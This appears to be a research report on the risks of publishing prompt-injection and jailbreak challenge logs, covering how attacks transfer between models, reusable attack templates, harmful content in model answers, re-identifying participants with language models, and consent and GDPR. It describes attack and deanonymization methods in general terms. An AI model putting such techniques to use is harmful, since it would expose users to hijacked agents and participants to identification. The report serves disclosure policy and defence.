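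*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which describes an industry consortium's test of jailbreak resistance, recommends a similar comparison. It suggests that organisers ask whether a release makes an attack substantially cheaper or easier, or only shows that a weakness exists. Experiments with challenge attacks rarely answer this question, because most measure only how often the attacks work on a new target, not how often attackers would succeed without the release.

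### Attacks that carry over to other models

The largest such experiment came after the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 successful attacks in their benchmark on 15 models. Each attack stayed in its original scenario, so the experiment measured transfer between models but not between tasks.

| Model the attacks had originally broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
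|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that broke a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks are enough against weaker models.

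The pattern is clear, but the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from only 44 attacks. In the main part of the contest, participants broke this model in 13 of 37 scenarios. Those scenarios may have been easier to attack on any model, which would raise the transfer rates of the 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack on one model to another, so some of the 44 may have started as attacks on weaker models. A fairer comparison would use attacks from the same scenarios for every source model.

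The source model helps an organiser judge the risk of publishing an attack, but it does not replace testing each attack, as Gray Swan did before choosing which Qwen attacks to release. An attack that broke Claude Opus 4.5 will probably work on many other models, including some the organiser never tested. An attack that broke only Qwen is almost no threat to users of Claude Opus 4.5, but it may well work on other weak models, some of which, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are commercial products.

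Uplift also depends on what else works against the target. About half of the benchmark's attacks worked on Qwen, so one more attack with a 60% success rate would add little. Only 2.5% (about 67 attacks) worked on Claude Opus 4.5. At least 22 of these had broken it before, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 attacks worked. An attacker targeting this model has few alternatives, so a reliable attack would add almost its full success rate.

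The riskiest attacks to publish may also be the most useful for defence. A developer looking for basic weaknesses in a new model would learn more from the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 than from hundreds that work only on Qwen.

### Reusable attack families

Some attacks also carry over between tasks, so someone who has one only needs to change a sentence or a few words to suit a new target. The Arena's largest family of near-identical texts worked in 21 scenarios, and the other four families covered between three and eight each.

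A template like this could give unskilled attackers a method that took an expert to find, and make each new attempt quicker. The whole family came from one participant, so perhaps nobody else had this template during the contest, but anyone could use it after publication.

The template worked at least once in each of the 21 scenarios it covered, but the search for families left out failed attacks, so it doesn't show how often the template failed. A criminal would also often have to guess details that the Arena gave its participants, such as the exact action to trigger, and a wrong guess could make the template useless.

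Templates are also easier to block than varied attacks. Attacks in the largest family had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical in meaning. A blocklist like the one in LLMail-Inject's second phase, which also caught paraphrases, might stop many copies. A published template would then be most dangerous to applications whose developers don't use such a filter or don't follow new releases.

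### Can attackers reuse a log for other tasks?

The organisers of LLMail-Inject tested whether emails written for their contest could help attack other applications. They ran all these tests on GPT-4o.

| Application | What the organisers changed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Nothing | 58% |
| Coding agent | The agent's instructions and the form of the data | 37% |
| Calendar assistant | A language model rewrote the attacks to delete an event | 45% |
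| File assistant | A language model rewrote the attacks to upload a file | 28% |

In the coding test, the agent had to analyse a data file that contained the emails, but it still had a tool for sending email, and the attacker still wanted it to send one. The calendar and file tests gave the attacker a new goal, so they are better evidence that a log from one contest can help attackers in another setting.

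Neither result measures uplift, because *LLMail-Inject* has no comparison group without the data. The language model that rewrote the attacks might have written good calendar attacks without seeing any emails from the contest. If attacks written that way had worked 40% of the time, the log would have added only five percentage points.

The same problem affects a test in which GPT-5.4 wrote 500 attacks from a summary of techniques in the log. These attacks succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2, but a persistent attacker who revised the failures could probably do better.

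This second test shows that an attacker may not need the log. GPT-5.4 worked from a description of the techniques and instructions for using them, both of which the organisers published. An organiser who withholds the exact attacks but publishes a detailed guide to them may still give attackers much of the benefit.

In 2023, Toyer and colleagues ran an older trial with a partial control. They took three promising attacks from Tensor Trust and adapted them to three real chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. They wanted a joke about the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, which all three chatbots refused to tell when simply asked. They tried each attack with ten wordings of the request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

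The comparison with irrelevant text showed that the successful attack worked because of its content, not just its length. It did not show whether an ordinary jailbreak from the web would have worked equally well. More dangerous requests took more effort. To get weapons instructions from Microsoft's Bing Chat, the team had to combine text from the game with a jailbreak of its own. These models are long outdated, so the trial is mainly useful as early evidence that attacks from a toy task can work on real products.

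### Dangerous content in the model's answers

A log can also help someone who never attacks a model. If a challenge asks participants to obtain weapons instructions and one succeeds, the model's answer may contain those instructions. A reader of the log can copy them, so the attack's success rate no longer matters, and the developer cannot undo the harm by improving the model. How much the log helps depends on what the answer adds to the information the reader could have found elsewhere.

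Most prompt injection challenges avoid this problem because the attacker's goal is harmless outside the game. In LLMail-Inject, a successful attack made the assistant send the word "confirmation" or an invented profit forecast. In Tensor Trust, it gave the attacker access to an imaginary bank account. Tensor Trust's organisers also removed a small number of entries that broke the game's terms, such as those containing adult content.

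Jailbreak research needs stricter rules. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) describes a release of attack templates with placeholders for the harmful requests. The researchers put examples of the full prompts and answers in a password-protected archive. This keeps dangerous answers out of public view but does little to stop people from copying the method, and a template with a placeholder may even be easier to reuse than a finished attack.

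MLCommons also withholds the methods, reserving the exact prompts, templates, code and model responses for authorised auditors and researchers. For each type of harm, Maple and colleagues considered how severe and reversible the worst realistic outcome would be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. The last question matters for uplift because instructions add little if the hard part is obtaining the materials.

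MLCommons gave special attention to weapons capable of mass harm because their use could be catastrophic and depends on specialist knowledge. It expects never to publish anything more detailed about them than average scores across all the models in a test. It gave equal attention to child sexual exploitation, where the content has no lawful purpose. Nobody should publish the answers models give in these tests, but child-safety experts advised that scores for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons therefore expects to publish those scores once it can measure them accurately.

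If answers are removed from the logs, outside researchers can no longer check whether a judge was right to call an attack successful. There is little reason to remove an answer that reveals an invented password, but there is strong reason to remove weapons instructions, even if the attack that produced them is old and widely known.

### Why publication might add little

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether published research helps attackers or defenders more, including whether attackers would have discovered the same thing independently and whether an adequate defence is possible. People who think that publishing attack logs gives attackers little help can cite both of these factors.

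Attackers already have plenty of public material. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) introduced JailbreakDB, a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. It contains fewer methods than that number suggests, because some entries are plain harmful requests with no special technique. But Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, found that a non-expert with only 70 known jailbreaks could reach success rates of up to 97%, averaged over 15 open-weight models.

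Known attacks vary in effectiveness. Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers only from 11.08% to 18.65%, averaged over 11 attacks and eight open-weight models. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. But an attacker would pick an attack that works well, so success rates for well-chosen jailbreaks are a better guide to what people can already do. A new log would have to contain more effective attacks than these to help attackers much against open-weight models.

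Toyer and colleagues made a similar argument when they published Tensor Trust's attacks. They thought jailbreak websites, which kept up with each new version of a chatbot, would be more useful to real attackers than examples from September 2023.

Attackers also seem to make little use of advanced methods that are already public. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,300 injections, about 12,000 from their scan of 1.2 billion web addresses and the rest from two other sources. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% simply told the model to do something else. In tests on 13 models, the injections worked at most 8% of the time.

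The HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust data had been public for about two years when the web archive collected these pages, so better attacks were available. But many of the people behind the injections were not criminals. In the main archive, about 80% of the injections came from the websites' own operators, and some were attempts to stop AI systems from using a site's content. Their use of simple methods is therefore weak evidence of what criminals would use.

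In April 2026, Google published a similar scan that looked more closely at malicious injections. It found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the data-theft attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research on a large scale.

Both scans are seriously limited because they found candidates by searching for familiar phrases, which made them much more likely to find simple attacks than disguised ones. Many successful emails in LLMail-Inject read like ordinary office messages and might have escaped such a search. Neither scan covered private email, where a criminal might send this kind of attack. The results show that simple injections are common on the web, but they can't show that advanced ones are rare everywhere.

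There is some direct evidence that attackers copy public jailbreaks. In a January 2025 study of how hackers used its Gemini model, Google reported a "handful" of cases in which they tried publicly known jailbreaks, according to Computer Weekly. In one case, Gemini wrote a short program to convert data from one format to another but refused a follow-up request. Attackers were therefore willing to use public jailbreaks, but gained little from them against a model whose developer was watching for misuse.

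Published attacks also tend to become less effective when developers train new models, as the fall in attack success from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro suggests. Organisers can speed this up by warning developers before release, as Lakera's team did with the weaker b3 attacks.

Withholding attacks can put defenders at a disadvantage. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of papers on the security of language technology came without usable public code. Skilled attackers may be able to rebuild an attack from the paper alone, while defenders lose time doing the same work. The 36% figure shows that missing code is common, but not that attackers have benefited from it.

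### Why publication might add much

The argument from patching works best for ordinary software, where a researcher can report a bug, wait for the fix and then publish. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Bazinska and colleagues call such weaknesses insecure features instead of bugs, because the same ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes a model useful. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that a company cannot solve this problem once and then stop working on it.

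If so, no waiting period can guarantee that a release is safe. But this argument is stronger for general methods than for particular texts. A developer can train a model to resist one published email without solving prompt injection, which makes that email less useful to criminals. The method behind it may still work in another form, especially if an attacker or a program can revise it.

Even a successful repair protects only the people who receive it. The developer of a closed model can replace it for all its users, but nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model, which is why Maple and colleagues consider publication especially risky for open-weight models. A small business might also keep an old model for years because a new one could disrupt its software. In the Arena, attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model, which suggests that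 such users are exposed to attacks developed against much stronger models.

Publication is also permanent, because an organiser can't make everyone delete their copies of a log. Withholding it leaves the option of releasing it later. MLCommons therefore treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. This rule is sensible for weapons instructions, but applying it to every log could justify withholding almost anything, because an organiser can nearly always imagine some serious misuse.

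A log could be more useful to an automated attacker than to a person, because a person may try a few of the best attacks, while a program can learn from hundreds of thousands of attempts, including the failures. Gray Swan has already used techniques from the Arena in this way, and a public log might help others build something like OpenAI's GPT-Red.

It is uncertain how much publishing the logs would help attackers, because nobody has compared the same attacker trained with and without a public challenge log. The attack programs that He and colleagues studied learned without contest logs, though varied human examples might have made their attacks less repetitive.

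Automation also lets attackers make more attempts. If a log raised the chance of success by only one percentage point, a criminal who sent a million emails would succeed 10,000 more times. Dziemian and colleagues similarly point out that low success rates can still matter when agents process thousands of outside messages a day. But so many attempts would also give a careful company more chances to notice and block the attack.

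The arguments on each side apply best to different kinds of log. Publishing another collection of password tricks against a 2023 model would probably help attackers very little, because similar attacks are easy to find and the task has little criminal use. Publishing a template that makes many current agents misuse their tools could help much more, especially if it works on models that resist nearly all public attacks. The total number of attacks in a log is a poor measure of this risk, since one such template could help attackers more than 100,000 failed attempts.

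### Has anyone measured uplift or found misuse?

No controlled study appears to have measured how much a released challenge log helps attackers. The closest experiments, in *LLMail-Inject*, show that attackers could reuse the data, but they do not show that attackers needed it.

There is also no known case of a crime being traced to a released challenge log. The organisers' papers report none, and neither do Google or Khodayari and colleagues. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice a concealed attack, companies rarely publish the attacks they detect, and criminals can change a few words of a copied text. Researchers could look for copying by comparing the roughly 15,300 injections from the web with public challenge logs. A close match would not prove where an attacker found a text, but a match with an unusual phrase that appears in only one log would be strong evidence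 that the text came from that log.

Measuring uplift would require two groups of attackers with similar skills. Both would attack the same new application for the same time, with full access to the web, but only one group would receive the log. The difference between their success rates would estimate the middle part of the formula. Counting attempts would also show whether the log made people faster. An organiser would have to run this experiment before publication, because afterwards the comparison group could download the log.

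A cheaper test could use automated attackers. An organiser could give one copy of an attack program the log and another copy only older public attacks, then allow both the same number of attempts. Gray Swan could still run this test with the 8,553 successful Arena attacks that it has not published. The result would apply only to that program and those targets, but it would include a comparison with older public attacks, which earlier reuse tests lacked.

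## Can participants be identified from the logs?

Organisers usually replace participants' names with codes before they publish an attack log, but readers may still be able to identify some participants, which privacy researchers call re-identification. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do this for a public challenge, so the best evidence comes from the fields in the logs and from experiments on other kinds of data.

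### How a reader could find a name

The simplest clue to a participant's identity is a personal detail in an attack. A participant might paste in an email with their own signature, or mention their real job to make a false request sound convincing. Details that seem harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth uniquely identify about 87% of people in the United States.

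A reader can also match times in the log with public information. Many contests have a leaderboard, and participants often post about their wins. If the log has only one success at the minute someone announced theirs, the record is probably that person's.

A pseudonymous identifier links all of a participant's records, so readers can combine clues that would reveal less on their own. One message might mention a city, another an unusual job and a third a recent conference.

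The last way to identify participants is by their writing style. Software can compare the spelling, punctuation and word choice in their messages with texts they have published under their own names. In a 2012 experiment with 100,000 blogs, Narayanan and colleagues picked the right author more than 20% of the time. Attack logs are probably harder to match, because attacks are often short, participants copy each other, and some of the text imitates a system message or comes from a language model. But if a participant sent hundreds of messages, there is plenty of text to compare. And if a participant later posts an attack online, anyone can find it in the log by searching for the exact words, without analysing style.

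### A finishing time and a nickname

Suppose the village library's contest has a public leaderboard, which shows that "OtterSpotter" solved the calendar level on Friday at 14:08. The organisers later publish the log with team numbers instead of names. In the log, three teams first solved that level on Friday.

| Team number in the log | First success on the calendar level |
|---|---|
| 12 | Friday, 11:40 |
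| 27 | Friday, 14:08 |
| 31 | Friday, 16:55 |

Only Team 27 fits. Its one member uses the same nickname on a birdwatching forum, where her profile gives her full name. The leaderboard mentioned only her success, but a reader can now use it to find all 180 emails she sent by filtering the log for Team 27. One ends with her work signature, which she forgot to delete. Another, sent after a long run of failures, is a stream of abuse at the assistant. She sent forty of the emails on a Tuesday afternoon when she was supposed to be at work.

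If the organisers had rounded the times to the nearest day, Team 27 would have been one of three possibilities. But a leaderboard often covers several levels. If 100 teams each solved three levels, with finishing days spread evenly and independently over a five-day contest, knowing the day for one level would leave about 20 teams, and knowing it for two would leave about four. With all three, there would be a 45% chance that only the right team remained.

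### What do the published logs contain?

Tensor Trust's log shares most features of the library case. Toyer and colleagues released player numbers and times, and the game had a leaderboard based on players' imaginary bank balances. Successful attacks and defences changed those balances, so someone with an old copy of the leaderboard might be able to work out the balances from the log and match players to their numbers. In their paper, Toyer and colleagues also thank some of the most active members of the game's group on Discord, a chat service, and several of the names look real. These names are a weak clue, because the people who talk most about a game do not necessarily play it most.

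The HackAPrompt playground log has timestamps too, but it links records by session. If a participant's code changes from one session to the next, someone who identifies a single record learns less than they would if the code stayed the same throughout the contest. They could still match a record's timestamp with a participant's post.

Lakera never asks players about themselves in Gandalf's levels, and it anonymized the session codes. It also searched the prompts for seven kinds of personal information, including email addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers. According to *Gandalf the Red*, a detector flagged about 700 of the 279,675 prompts. A language model rejected most of these as false alarms, and people checked the remaining 78. They found 33 prompts with real personal details, which Lakera removed. Of these, 25 contained email addresses, five contained IP addresses and three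 contained phone numbers.

That is about one prompt in 8,500, which suggests that players of a password game rarely give away contact details. The true number could be higher, since nobody checked the roughly 620 prompts that the language model had rejected. Lakera also did not search for people's names, because players often invent characters and software cannot tell invented names from real ones. It did not search for employers or job titles either.

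*LLMail-Inject* states that its dataset contains no personal information. The dataset gives a code for each team and a time for each submission, but much about the teams is public elsewhere. In Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), the organisers promised a live scoreboard throughout the event. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), they credited the top four teams, stated how many tasks each had solved and quoted their members. They named the employer behind two of the teams and credited one winner only by an account name. *LLMail-Inject* also includes the winning teams' descriptions of their methods.

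The contest rules on Microsoft's website explain how to calculate a team's score from which tasks it solved and when. A reader could therefore rebuild the ranking from the log and compare it with the scoreboard, which might link a code in the log to a team name. If a winner had described an unusual method, finding that method under the same code would support the match.

Removing the times would not fully prevent identification. Under the rules, solving a task late could reduce its points by at most 25%, so the list of tasks each team solved would still give a rough ranking. The dataset is therefore more accurately described as pseudonymous than as free of personal information.

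The winners have less to lose from such a match than other teams, because they accepted public credit and chose to explain their methods. But they may not want every failed email linked to their names. Lower-ranked teams, which received no comparable credit, may also appear on a saved copy of the scoreboard. A team could have one to five members, so a code might belong to one person or to several colleagues, in which case it would not show who wrote a given email.

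### What happened with other datasets?

In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the *New York Times* soon identified one woman from searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it. Much like a challenge log, the file used a code to link many short texts by the same person. The searches were more revealing, though, because people search for things that matter in their own lives, while players mostly write about an invented password or email.

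Matching finishing times with a leaderboard is more like the attack on the Netflix Prize data. Netflix had released about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings and their dates were enough to identify 99% of subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. The researchers then compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two strong matches.

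The times at which someone solved eight levels could identify them in much the same way. But many participants never get that far. In the Gandalf experiment, players solved fewer than two levels on average, so most left few results to match.

Conversations with chatbots contain far more personal information than Gandalf's prompts. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. People had pasted in real documents to get help with them. The rates are not directly comparable with Lakera's because the methods differed, but contest participants have less reason to paste in anything real. The exception might be a contest with realistic office tasks, where participants could find it convenient to adapt an old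 work email for an attack.

Language models have since made it easier to identify people from ordinary text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews about how people use AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave the interviews with scientists to a model with web search and had it look for publications that matched the projects they described. Li re-identified the scientists in six of the 24 interviews that mentioned a specific project.

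In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) re-identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection. They also designed a method for linking two sets of pseudonymous texts. A model extracts clues about each writer, a search finds people with similar clues, and the model compares the best candidates. The method works from free text, whereas the Netflix attack needed a table of ratings and dates, so someone could try it on a challenge log and a forum where participants discuss the contest.

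Both results come from small groups of scientists, who are unusually easy to find because they publish their work. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews, and in the first round their main method produced a confident match for 61. They repeated the search and generally accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Some may be wrong, because a model can repeat a mistake, and outsiders can't check the matches without the interviewees' real names.

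To measure accuracy, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews using facts about real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without any web search, three models still identified 15% to 28%, using what they had learned in training.

The rates for a challenge log would almost certainly be lower than these, because everyone in the test had a public profile and the interviews were about their work. Results also varied by occupation. On average, the set-ups confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Security researchers who enter challenges may be more like the professors, since some of them publish papers or blog posts about their attacks. Someone could trace a distinctive method in a log to its author, just as Li traced a description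 of a project to a scientist.

### What harm could follow?

The harm from being identified depends on what the participant wrote. Being known to enjoy password puzzles is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an attack based on a real work email might name a client or an unreleased product. If the participant works for a security company, rivals could also see which methods its staff tried and how often they failed.

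Some contests reward people for writing things they would not say elsewhere. At DEF CON 31, for example, one task was to make a chat model show bias, so a participant might write a racist question to earn points. Years later, an employer could see the question beside the participant's name without seeing the rules that explain why they wrote it.

The Tensor Trust log poses an unusual risk because it includes the secret access codes that players chose for their accounts. Many are probably jokes or long phrases designed to confuse the model, but a few could be passwords that players also use elsewhere. A criminal can do little with a password that has no name attached, but one who learns the player's identity can try the password on that person's email account.

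Re-identification can also harm people who never took part. Wen and Li found that when the right name had appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Someone with a similar career could be blamed for a participant's offensive text and have no easy way to prove they didn't write it.

### What do the remedies destroy?

Each of the main technical remedies removes something that researchers might want to study.

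| Remedy | What it makes harder | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove personal details | Finding names and other clues in the text | Exact attacks to rerun |
| Make times less precise | Matching records with leaderboards and posts | How quickly people revise attacks and how methods spread |
| Use a new code for each session | Finding a participant's whole history | Tries before a first success, and reliable counts of people |
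| Drop rare records | Singling out unusual participants | Some of the most original and persistent attackers |
| Apply differential privacy | Learning whether any one person took part | The original texts and sequences |

#### Removing personal details

Wen and Li tested several ways of editing text on 143 of their artificial interviews. They chose interviews that at least one of 12 set-ups had already identified, so the rates in the table are much higher than for a typical interview. Each rate is the average across the 12 set-ups.

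| Edit | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask these details, then paraphrase the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a specially trained model marks as revealing | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking names is the standard method for large datasets, but at least one set-up could still identify the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job combined with a project and a time period.

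False details worked better, but Wen and Li chose them using a list of true facts about each person, which a contest organiser would not normally have. Some models also detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors.

Telling the models to protect people's privacy reduced the average to 21.6%, lower than any of the edits did. This is useful for a company that runs a chatbot but not for an organiser who publishes a log, because a reader who wants to identify someone can leave the instruction out.

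Editing also does more damage to an attack than to an interview. A paraphrased interview may still show what someone thinks about AI, but a paraphrased attack may stop working, or start working when the original failed. Lakera avoided this problem by deleting 33 whole prompts, which hardly affected the dataset. If personal details were common, deletion would leave gaps in many players' sequences of prompts.

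An organiser replacing Tensor Trust's access codes would have to make the same replacement everywhere, because a code can appear in a player's defence and in other players' attacks. Some codes also influenced the model's behaviour, so swapping one for a random word could change the result of a rerun.

#### Hiding times and links

An organiser could round times to the day and number each team's attempts. Researchers would still know the order of a team's attempts, but not whether a revision took six minutes or six hours. If two teams used the same method on the same day, researchers could no longer tell which team used it first. They could still reproduce Tensor Trust's chart of popular strategies, because it uses weekly totals.

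Publishers can also shift all of a team's times by the same secret amount. This preserves the gaps between attempts, but a leaderboard can reveal the same gaps. If it shows that OtterSpotter solved two levels 47 hours and 13 minutes apart, a reader can search the log for that gap to find the team.

Giving each team a new code every day would limit the damage from a match. Someone who identified Team 27 from its success on Friday would see only Friday's emails. But a team that failed 300 times on Monday and succeeded on its 201st try the next day would look like two teams, one that never succeeded and one that needed 201 tries instead of 501. The team success rate would fall from one out of one to one out of two. The comparison of LLMail-Inject's detectors relied on both the team success rate and the number of tries.

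The separation may not last either, because people reuse their own work. A reader who finds nearly the same unusual template under a Monday code and a Tuesday code can guess that both codes belong to one team.

#### Dropping people who stand out

Removing the most unusual participants protects those who are easiest to recognise, such as a contest's winner or the only person who wrote in a particular language. But these may be the people researchers most want to study, such as the participant who wrote the most widely successful family of attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

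#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person. Let D and D′ be two versions of a log that differ only in whether they include one participant's records. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. When ε is small, any result is almost as likely without the participant as with them, so it reveals very little about whether they took part. The guarantee holds whatever else a reader knows, including the leaderboard.

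A common way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to a count. Suppose 40 teams solved a task. Adding or removing one team changes that count by at most one, so with ε = 0.5 the organiser can use noise with an average size of two. The published figure might be 38 or 43, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Email counts are harder to protect. If one team could send up to 1,000 emails, the noise would have to be 1,000 times larger to hide that team's participation. The organiser could count only the first ten emails from each team, but that would discard most of the evidence about persistence.

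Differential privacy works well for statistics but cannot protect a table of original attacks, because each text appears in the table only if someone wrote it. An organiser could instead train a model on the log with differential privacy and publish artificial attacks generated by the model. These might help train a detector, but they would not show what any participant actually tried from one attempt to the next.

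#### Allowing for better models

It is also hard to know how much protection is enough, because better tools for identifying people may appear after a log is published. On Wen and Li's 143 unedited interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Some of that gap may come from differences other than the models' age, but models released in a few years may still be able to identify participants whom today's models cannot.

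Organisers can give players some protection before a contest begins by assigning them random nicknames and leaving finishing times off the leaderboard. They could then publish detailed attack sequences with less risk of someone matching them to players, although players could still reveal who they are in their attacks or in posts about their wins.

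## What permission does publication need?

An organiser can get participants' permission to publish through the contest rules, but an attack log may also contain other people's words, and it always contains the output of someone's model. Some material is unlawful to publish even if every participant agrees.

### What were participants told?

Tensor Trust's players received the clearest notice. Toyer and colleagues told them in a consent form that the game was research and that the team planned to release everything players submitted, along with times and random identifiers linking each player's entries. The form also asked players not to enter real passwords or anything else they wanted to keep private. Players consented by creating an account.

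Participants in LLMail-Inject accepted Microsoft's contest rules when they signed up. The rules quoted in the *LLMail-Inject* paper give Microsoft an irrevocable licence to use entries for any purpose, including marketing its products, and allow it to put them in a public dataset "without further permission from you".

Prompt Labs' *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023) announced that the company would publish all submissions after "anonymizing" them, which meant withholding email addresses and other personal details that participants supplied separately from their prompts. The company would still publish any personal details in the prompts themselves. Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* later called the release "anonymized", which could mislead anyone who had not read the definition in the rules.

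Gandalf's players had less explicit notice that their prompts might be published. Lakera's *Privacy Policy* (2024) says that the company logs what players type, may use the information for security research and new services, and may share de-identified information. The sections on use and sharing do not mention publishing prompts. This version dates from six weeks after the Gandalf experiment ended, so players may have seen different wording.

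Confirmed wording is missing for the main exercise at DEF CON 31, so it is unclear what its participants agreed to.

Under the terms in force before the Arena's October 2026 relaunch, entrants gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share submissions "for any purpose". Gray Swan therefore had their permission to publish far more of the Arena log than it did.

### Is a line in the rules informed consent?

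A participant can accept a contract without reading it, but informed consent requires the person to understand what will happen and what the risks are. If organizers tell participants only that entries may appear on a public website, participants may not realize that a code will link all their failed attempts, that strangers may train commercial products on those attempts, or that nobody can recall the copies.

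Tensor Trust's form comes closest to this standard, since it mentions the times and linking codes. But it does not explain that someone might use them to identify a player, or what happens if a player later changes their mind. Microsoft's rules are more explicit about commercial use, but they read as a transfer of rights and do not explain any risk to the participant. An organiser could do better by showing entrants a sample row from the future log before they sign up.

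Ethics review does not necessarily fill these gaps. Before launching the game, Toyer and colleagues asked their university's research-protection office whether they needed ethics-board approval, and were told they did not. That answer does not mean a board examined the consent form and found it adequate. Under US federal rules, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so a board could approve a challenge without considering whether criminals might use the published attacks.

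### When is a coded log personal data?

The GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, covers personal data, which is information about a person who can be identified by means someone is reasonably likely to use. Attacks can count as personal data even when they reveal nothing private. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers were personal data, and an attack log similarly records how well someone performed a task.

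It is harder to say whether replacing names with codes takes a log outside the law. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court considered comments that an EU agency had collected from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key. The case arose under a parallel law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data as the GDPR does.

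The Court ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. It also ruled that the agency's duty to tell commenters who would receive their comments depended on whether the agency could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

An organiser that keeps a list of accounts and codes therefore still holds personal data, and should tell participants about a planned release before they start typing. The ruling helps less when an organiser publishes a log, because anyone could read it, including a rival with a saved copy of the leaderboard. Lakera's *gandalf rct subsampled*, part of the Gandalf release, includes a 32-character user code and a time for each prompt. Whether such a row is personal data depends on what other information a reader could match it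 with.

Organisers can reduce this risk by making recipients agree to conditions. NIST, for example, forbids participants in its generative AI challenges from passing on the data it supplies or trying to identify anyone in that data. The MIT licence includes neither condition.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR, so that data would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify anyone from it. The EU's data-protection authorities objected in February 2026 that the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data too much. Under the proposed wording, an organiser with the key would still hold personal data.

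If the GDPR applies, the organiser needs a legal basis for publishing. Consent must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give, and a clause in a long set of rules may not meet those requirements. The organiser can instead claim a legitimate interest, such as security research, but must weigh it against the participants' interests. Lakera's policy cites legitimate interests for developing new technology and uses consent mainly for purposes such as marketing.

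### Can participants withdraw?

Suppose OtterSpotter, the birdwatcher from the village library's contest, asks the organisers to remove her 180 emails a year after they published the log. The organisers can delete her rows from their own copy, but hundreds of people may have downloaded the file, and some may have trained detectors on it. Deletion could also draw attention to her, because anyone with both versions could compare them and see which team was missing.

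Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses unlawful. An organiser can refuse to erase published data if erasure would seriously damage research. If it does have to erase the data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold it about the request. An "irrevocable" licence in the contest rules does not override these rights, because it concerns the use of the text, not the participant's privacy.

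To remove someone's entries on request, the organiser also has to be able to find them. Destroying the list that connects accounts with codes makes participants harder to identify, but the organiser may then be unable to tell which entries belong to the person asking. Keeping the list through a waiting period between the contest and the release would let people withdraw before their entries are published.

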